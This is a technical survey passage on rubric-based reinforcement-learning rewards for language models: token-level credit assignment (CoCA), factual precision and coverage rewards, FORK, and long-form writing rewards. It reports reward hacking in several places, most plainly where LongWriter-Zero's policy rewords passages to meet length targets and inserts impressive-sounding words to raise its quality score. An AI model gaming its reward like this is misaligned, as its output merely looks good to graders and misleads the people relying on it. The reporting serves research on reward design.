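Even a criterion of the right size normally affects every token in an answer equally. *CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rubric fixed and changes which tokens get the credit, using Criterion-Aware Credit Assignment. Zhang and colleagues' capability-awareness method has the same abbreviation, but it tightens or relaxes the criteria.

It first divides an answer's advantage among the criteria. It omits the division by the standard deviation, so criterion $j$ contributes $A_{ij} = w_j(v_{ij}-p_j)/W$, where $p_j$ is its pass rate in the group. Suppose the bus rubric has two equally weighted criteria, cost and winter range, and half of the reports meet each. A report that meets only the cost criterion gets +0.25 for cost and −0.25 for winter range. These sum to zero, so the policy would learn nothing from this report if it were trained on the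 ordinary advantage.

The method next finds the tokens that each criterion concerns. It runs the finished answer through the policy twice, once after the original prompt and once after the same prompt with the criterion added. At each token $t$, it measures how much the added criterion changes the policy's next-token probabilities. The measure $d_{ij,t}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and can't exceed about 0.69. In the bus report, adding the winter criterion should change the probabilities most in the paragraph about winter range.

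The method turns these values into token weights, which average 1 over the $T_i$ tokens of the answer, and uses them to calculate a separate advantage for each token:

$$\omega_{ij,t} = T_i\,\frac{e^{\beta d_{ij,t}}}{\sum_u e^{\beta d_{ij,u}}}, \qquad \hat A_{i,t} = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\omega_{ij,t}.$$

A larger $\beta$ concentrates the credit on fewer tokens. The team set $\beta$ to 5 for medicine and 3 for science. At $\beta = 5$, a token with the largest possible change gets 32 times the weight of a token with no change. To save computation, they calculated token weights only for the two criteria that contributed most to each answer and spread the credit for the others evenly across tokens.

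In the example, the cost section now gets mostly positive credit and the winter paragraph mostly negative credit. Such conflicts are common in ordinary rubric training. The share of answers in which at least one criterion's contribution had the opposite sign to the overall advantage reached 55% in medicine and 50% in science.

### Comparison with uniform credit

The team trained Qwen3-8B for 400 steps on the medical and science prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards*, and tested it on seven benchmarks. They also trained versions that spread the credit in other ways:

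| How training spread the credit | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 55.3 |
| Equally over all tokens | 60.3 |
| One set of token weights for all criteria | 61.7 |
| Separate token weights for each criterion | 64.5 |
| Separate weights, randomly reassigned to tokens | 53.1 |

Because the criteria and judge stayed the same, this comparison isolates the effect of where credit goes. Randomly reassigning the token advantages kept the same mix of large and small values but made the policy worse than before training, so the gain comes from matching credit to the right tokens. The method also beat POW3R, which averaged 61.1. On the two multiple-choice tests, where the correct answers are known, it gained 3.8 and 2.8 points over equal credit, so the improvement doesn't depend only on a judge's opinion of quality. It gained 4.1 points with Qwen3-4B but only 1.3 with Olmo3-7B, a model from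 a different family.

The choice of relevance measure greatly affects the results. When the team replaced Jensen–Shannon divergence with forward KL divergence, another common measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the average fell to 59.2, below the score for equal credit. They suggest that Jensen–Shannon divergence works better because it limits extreme values.

To check the token weights more directly, they had GPT-6 Astra mark the relevant words for 1,000 pairs of a criterion and an answer, and reviewed a fifth of the annotations by hand. The average change in predictions was larger on the marked words than on the other words in 98.8% of pairs. It was at least twice as large in 47% of medical pairs and 62% of science pairs, so the weights are usually higher on the right passage, but often only moderately. This check suits criteria whose content appears in the answer.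 If the bus report omits winter range, there is no passage to mark, and the penalty has to fall on words about something else.

### Why the method doesn't imitate the better predictions

Self-distillation would be simpler because it trains the policy to imitate the changed predictions directly, but it did poorly on its own in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and Zhu and colleagues got the same result. Used alone, it lowered the average score to 50.4, and adding it to ordinary rubric training lowered the score from 60.3 to 56.7.

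They also give an example of how imitating a better teacher can reduce the reward:

| Possible next word | Reward | Student's probability | Teacher's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 5% | 30% |
| Middling | 0.5 | 45% | 5% |
| Worst | 0 | 50% | 65% |

The teacher's average reward is 0.325, and the student's is 0.275. But a small step toward the teacher mostly moves probability away from the middling word, and about 80% of it goes to the worst word, so the student's average reward falls at first. Criterion-Aware Credit Assignment avoids this by using the changed predictions only to identify which tokens a criterion concerns. It uses the judge's verdicts to determine whether to encourage or discourage those tokens.

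Distillation can still help. One run in *RuACT* combines a fixed rubric with distillation from the full rubric, using distillation only when the teacher's answer, written with help, scores higher. That run averaged 47.1 on the two medical tests, compared with 45.6 for the fixed rubric alone. Checking whether the teacher's answer is better may explain much of the difference.

### From short answers to long reports

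Zhu and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens, as *RuACT* did. A 2,000-word report would fit within this limit, but the tests cover medical and science questions, two of the tests are multiple-choice, and none focuses on long reports. There are reasons to expect the method to work less well on long texts.

One comes from the formula for the token weights. Suppose 80 tokens concern a criterion, adding the criterion changes the predictions by the same amount at each of them, and it changes nothing elsewhere. At $\beta = 5$, those 80 tokens receive this share of the criterion's credit:

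| Length of the answer | Equal credit | Change of 0.2 | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens | 20% | 40% | 89% |
| 2,700 tokens | 3% | 8% | 49% |

A moderate change in predictions directs 40% of the credit to the right passage in the short answer but only 8% in the bus report, where even the largest possible change leaves half of the credit elsewhere. A larger $\beta$ would concentrate the credit more, but it would also magnify chance differences across thousands of irrelevant tokens. In the experiments, scores fell when $\beta$ was too high.

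The training rubrics were short, and calculating token weights for all their criteria instead of two raised the average score by only 0.5 points in medicine and 0.3 in science. But a rubric for a long report might have 30 criteria, and calculating weights for only two could leave most of the useful credit spread evenly across the report's tokens.

Some criteria also apply to more than one passage. If the bus report's conclusion contradicts its cost table, changing either could fix the contradiction, but penalizing the table would be a mistake if the table is correct. For a criterion about the structure of the whole report, it may be reasonable to spread credit equally across the text.

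None of these experiments varies both the size of the criteria and the spread of credit. A direct test for long texts would train policies on the same report-writing prompts with a broad and a fine version of each rubric, giving each topic the same total weight in both. It would compare equal credit with token-level credit for each version, and separately test whether the report is coherent as a whole. Rewards for individual claims are another way to make credit more local, and researchers have tested them on long answers.

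## Long answers: rewarding supported claims and required points

A long answer can contain false statements or leave out things the reader needed. A judge can find false statements by checking each claim, and omissions by checking the answer against a list of required points. *Beyond Precision* (2026) defines factual precision as the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports, and factual recall as the share of the important facts that the answer covers. The usual rubric reward mostly measures recall.

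A model can easily raise either measure alone without improving its answer. If each claim in the bus report has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, a report with 10 claims has a 74% chance of containing no errors, and one with 30 claims has a 40% chance. When the reward requires every claim to be right, the easiest way to earn it is therefore to write less. When the reward only counts required points, an extra sentence can raise the score but not lower it, so answers tend to get longer, as they did in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run.

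*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) tried to prevent short answers by adding two terms to precision:

$$r = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,P.$$

$T$ is the number of claims in the answer, and $F$ is the number of those claims that evidence supports. $P$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The second term rewards detail, but it counts any supported fact, even an irrelevant one such as a fact about the history of the diesel engine in a report on electric buses.

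In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five factuality methods, including one that uses this formula. After training with the formula, 36% of the model's biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt. Apart from two results on long answers, none of the five methods significantly beat the untrained model on a common set of tests. The run with this formula used only a tenth of the published amount of training, so it is weak evidence against the method.

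### Required and optional key points

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, replaced the general reward for detail with a list of key points for each question. Two models draft lists independently, and a third merges them into one list of up to 25 points, each either required or optional. If an answer covers $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage is

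$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\,r_c/r_t & \text{if a required point is missing,}\\ 0.8 + 0.2\,o_c/o_t & \text{if none is missing.}\end{cases}$$

With five required and four optional points, an answer that misses one required point but covers everything else scores 0.64, while an answer with all five required points and no optional ones scores 0.8. Optional points can't make up for a missing required point, as they can in an ordinary weighted sum. But the required points count equally, so missing the most important one lowers the score no more than missing any other.

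The measure of support, $G$, is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer, and 0 if it finds even one. The team compared four kinds of reward:

- support only, $G$;
- support with general proxies for richness, $G + 0.1\log(1+F) + 0.1P$, where $F$ counts supported sentences;
- coverage only, $C$;
- a soft combination, either $0.5G + 0.5C$ or $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1P$.

The combinations are soft because an answer with an unsupported sentence still earns credit for what it covers.

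The team trained two small models with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, half of them with a source document. Four factual tests resemble the training tasks. Two others do not: CL-bench, which marks answers against task-specific checklists, and a set of creative-writing prompts, where a judge compares each answer with a fixed model's. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench | Creative writing wins |
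|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Support with proxies | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |
| Support and coverage | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| Support, coverage and preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but coverage fell by 12.5 points and creative-writing wins fell by almost half. Rewarding coverage alone did the opposite. It gave the best results on the two unfamiliar tests, but the share of fully supported answers fell by more than half.

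The three-part combination raised support by 5.9 points, coverage by 4.0, CL-bench by 1.0 and creative-writing wins by 8.4. With the other model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, support rose from 20.6% to 38.2%, coverage from 36.4% to 46.1%, CL-bench from 6.4% to 9.5% and creative-writing wins from 4.6% to 5.8%. No other reward improved all four measures for both models. The small preference term seems to matter for creative writing, since the combination without it fell below the untrained model on those prompts.

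One odd test result distorts the Qwen averages. On biographies written from memory, the untrained model's coverage was 39%, but every trained version scored 4% or 5%, even the one trained only for coverage. The untrained DeepSeek model also scored 5%, so the 39% may be a mistake. Without this test, rewarding support alone lowers coverage by about 5 points instead of 12.5, and the three-part combination looks better, raising support from 25% to 36% and coverage from 48% to 65%.

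The DeepSeek figures are also inconsistent. The support-only and proxy results appear to be swapped between the paper's summary table and its detailed tables. In the detailed tables, the three-part reward averages 45% support and 44% coverage. These figures differ from those in the summary table but are still well above the untrained model's.

Even with the soft combination, one unsupported sentence among 30 loses the same half point as 30 unsupported sentences. If a policy has a 15% chance of writing a fully supported answer, all eight rollouts in a group fail about 27% of the time. They then all get the same support score, so only coverage and preference affect the update. The share of supported sentences would still distinguish the rollouts, but Wang and colleagues didn't try it as a reward. They also report that multiplying coverage by support, so that one unsupported sentence removes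 the credit for coverage too, transfers poorly to unfamiliar tasks, but none of their tables includes that version.

### Making unnecessary sentences cost something

Under the soft combination, a true but useless sentence costs nothing. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, designed a reward called FORK that counts a sentence in an answer's favor only if it is both correct and needed:

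1. A model splits the answer into units of about one sentence each and discards greetings and headings.
2. A grader checks each criterion in the rubric and lists the units that help meet it. Each criterion has one credit, which these units share equally.
3. The grader sets a threshold for the answer. A unit counts as needed if its total credit reaches the threshold.
4. The grader separately decides whether each unit is factually correct.

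Precision, $P$, is now the share of units that are both needed and correct. Recall, $R$, is the ordinary weighted share of criteria met. The reward combines them as

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R},$$

which is low whenever either one is low. A $\beta$ above 1 gives recall more influence.

For example, a four-sentence answer about the buses is graded on a rubric with three equally weighted criteria: the 12-year cost, the winter range and the depot wiring. Every sentence in the answer is correct.

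| Sentence | Criterion it serves | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gives the 12-year cost | Cost | 0.5 |
| 2. Gives the same cost in other words | Cost | 0.5 |
| 3. Gives the winter range | Winter range | 1 |
| 4. Describes the depot wiring | Depot wiring | 1 |

The answer meets all three criteria, so an ordinary rubric reward is 1 with or without sentence 2. Under FORK, a threshold of 0.6 excludes both cost sentences, which lowers precision to 0.5 and the reward, with $\beta = 1$, to 0.67, although sentence 1 has nothing wrong with it. A threshold of 0.5 admits both, so the repetition doesn't lower the reward. Sharing credit between the two sentences can't by itself distinguish the original from the repeat.

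The published instructions to the grader include a step that the paper's formula omits. Among the units that reach the threshold, the grader removes any that only repeat an earlier one. With a threshold of 0.5, it would remove sentence 2, giving a precision of 0.75 and a reward of 0.86. If the policy had left that sentence out, the reward would be 1.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts, the same model and data that Mahmoud and colleagues used, and had GPT-5.4 grade the results. The win rate is against the untrained model, and the judge doesn't see the rubric.

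| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | n/a | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rubric with prohibitions weighted more | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
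| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK kept about three quarters of the ordinary rubric's gain in recall while more than doubling its precision. With $\beta = 1.25$, recall matched the ordinary rubric's at 35.8%, and precision was still 49.0%. On HealthBench, the win rate was 74.1% with FORK and 7.1% with the ordinary rubric. OnlineRubrics produced the 10.6% and 22.1% that the abstract attributes to the ordinary rubric. On ResearchQA, however, a science policy trained with FORK had lower recall than one trained with the ordinary rubric (58.9% compared with 64.4%).

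Mahmoud and colleagues left open whether changing the balance of criteria would prevent the decline. Two rows show the results of trying this. Giving more weight to criteria that forbid something barely helped. Adding one criterion for necessity and another for correctness also barely helped, perhaps because two items in a long list have little influence on the total.

FORK mostly preserved the model's accuracy rather than improving it. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.4 rated factual correctness at 4.90 before training, 3.77 after ordinary rubric training and 4.81 after FORK. Completeness rose from 4.83 to 5.73 with FORK, which helps explain why the judge preferred the FORK-trained model's answers to the untrained model's.

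The win rates depend heavily on the instructions to the judge. One variant of FORK, which wrote separate precision criteria before training, won 20.7% of medical comparisons under the first set of instructions and 88.6% under another. FORK itself won 68.0% and 84.8%, so its advantage over the untrained model is more reliable than any exact win rate. Necessity was also hard to grade during training. The training grader's verdicts on it correlated at only 0.53 with the majority verdict of three stronger models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness.

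### Long writing without a list of required facts

A story or an opinion piece may have no fixed set of facts to check. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, the state of this work in mid-2025, used three separate rewards for texts of up to 14,000 tokens:

- Length. A model predicts a suitable range of word counts for the request. A text within the range earns 1, and one half as long as the minimum earns 0.5.
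- Quality. A model trained on human preferences scores the whole text for qualities such as fluency and coherence.
- Format. The output must consist of one planning segment and one answer, and repeated passages lose credit.

The team calculated a GRPO advantage for each reward and averaged the three, as Xia and colleagues later did with groups of criteria.

The finished 32-billion-parameter model scored 8.69 out of 10 on WritingBench, compared with 8.55 for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. But the rewards account for only part of this performance. On the team's own writing test, which uses a chess-style Elo rating, the model scored 668 when trained with the three rewards alone, 1,221 when it also planned before writing, and 1,447 after extra pretraining on books and articles. The team didn't remove the rewards one at a time or compare them with a single combined score, so the results don't show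 whether separating them helped.

The policy also learned to exploit the rewards. It reworded earlier passages to reach the required length, opened stories with stock phrases such as "Early morning...", and inserted sophisticated-sounding words that raised the quality model's score. Wu and colleagues reduced these habits with stronger checks for repetition but didn't eliminate them. The quality reward doesn't check facts in detail, so a coherent text with invented facts could score well.

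*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) instead used a separate rubric for each writing request. A model proposes 15 to 20 qualities to assess, merges them into five to eight, and describes several levels of performance for each. The rubric stays fixed while the policy changes, and the policy's prompt includes it during training. After training, a small model writes a rubric for each new request, so the prompt still includes one. The policy can therefore safely depend on having a rubric, unlike the policy that Zhou and colleagues tested without one.

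The table gives WritingBench scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for policies based on Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Rubric written in one step | Rubric proposed, merged and detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.719 | 0.816 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 | 0.863 |

The untrained model scored 0.681, and imitation without a rubric reached 0.725. Writing the rubrics more carefully raised the score by 0.097 at both stages, twice the gain from reinforcement learning. Part of that advantage comes from choosing better examples to imitate and giving better guidance at test time, so not all of it comes from a better reward. Four human experts also rated the trained model higher than the untrained one, 0.708 to 0.546.

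These results support fixed rubrics for writing over a short run of reinforcement learning, with two passes through roughly 4,000 prompts. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare fixed rubrics with changing ones, which gave RARE a gain of almost 4 points in script writing.

Both projects score the text as a whole for structure and coherence. Zhao and colleagues argue that organization and consistency depend on how parts of a text relate, so a score for them need not belong to any particular token. Their training algorithm therefore treats each response as one unit when it limits the size of an update. FORK makes a similar exception for criteria about tone, organization or consistency, which its grader assigns to the whole response without listing individual sentences. Neither writing project compared whole-text scoring with assigning credit to smaller parts of the text. They also didn't report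 separate scores for coherence, so the evidence that it improved comes mainly from overall ratings and preferences.

### Unit size or missing objective

Only one of these experiments changes little besides the size of the unit. Ryu and colleagues trained two policies with a simpler version of FORK, in which the grader directly decides whether each unit is needed. The units were sentences for one policy and the text between line breaks for the other.

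| Reward | Recall | Win rate | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precision objective | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Precision by line | 35.7% | 37.8% | 5,775 |
| Precision by sentence | 33.8% | 44.0% | 4,312 |

Adding a precision objective mattered much more here than the size of the unit. It raised the win rate by 35 to 41 points, while using sentences instead of lines as the unit raised it by 6 points and shortened the answers by a quarter. The overall-preference reward reached a 65.4% win rate without dividing the answer into units, though it covered less of the rubric.

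The trade-off in *From Refuse to Richness* also concerns objectives, because every version used the same sentences and key points and differed only in what the reward counted. LongWriter-Zero tests a set of objectives together, and Writer-R1 tests a way of writing rubrics. Writer-R1 merges 20 qualities into a handful, which makes each criterion broader, but it also changes the criteria's content and descriptions.

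None of these four projects gives credit to individual sentences in training, even when the judge marks them separately. FactAlign, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, does train on labels for individual sentences. Its released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points on a combined measure of precision and recall, but the version that Amatya and colleagues retrained fell 2.6 points below its baseline. They left out FactAlign's general-purpose data, and the original developers had also seen a slight drop without it, so the released model's gain may depend more on the training mixture than on the sentence labels.
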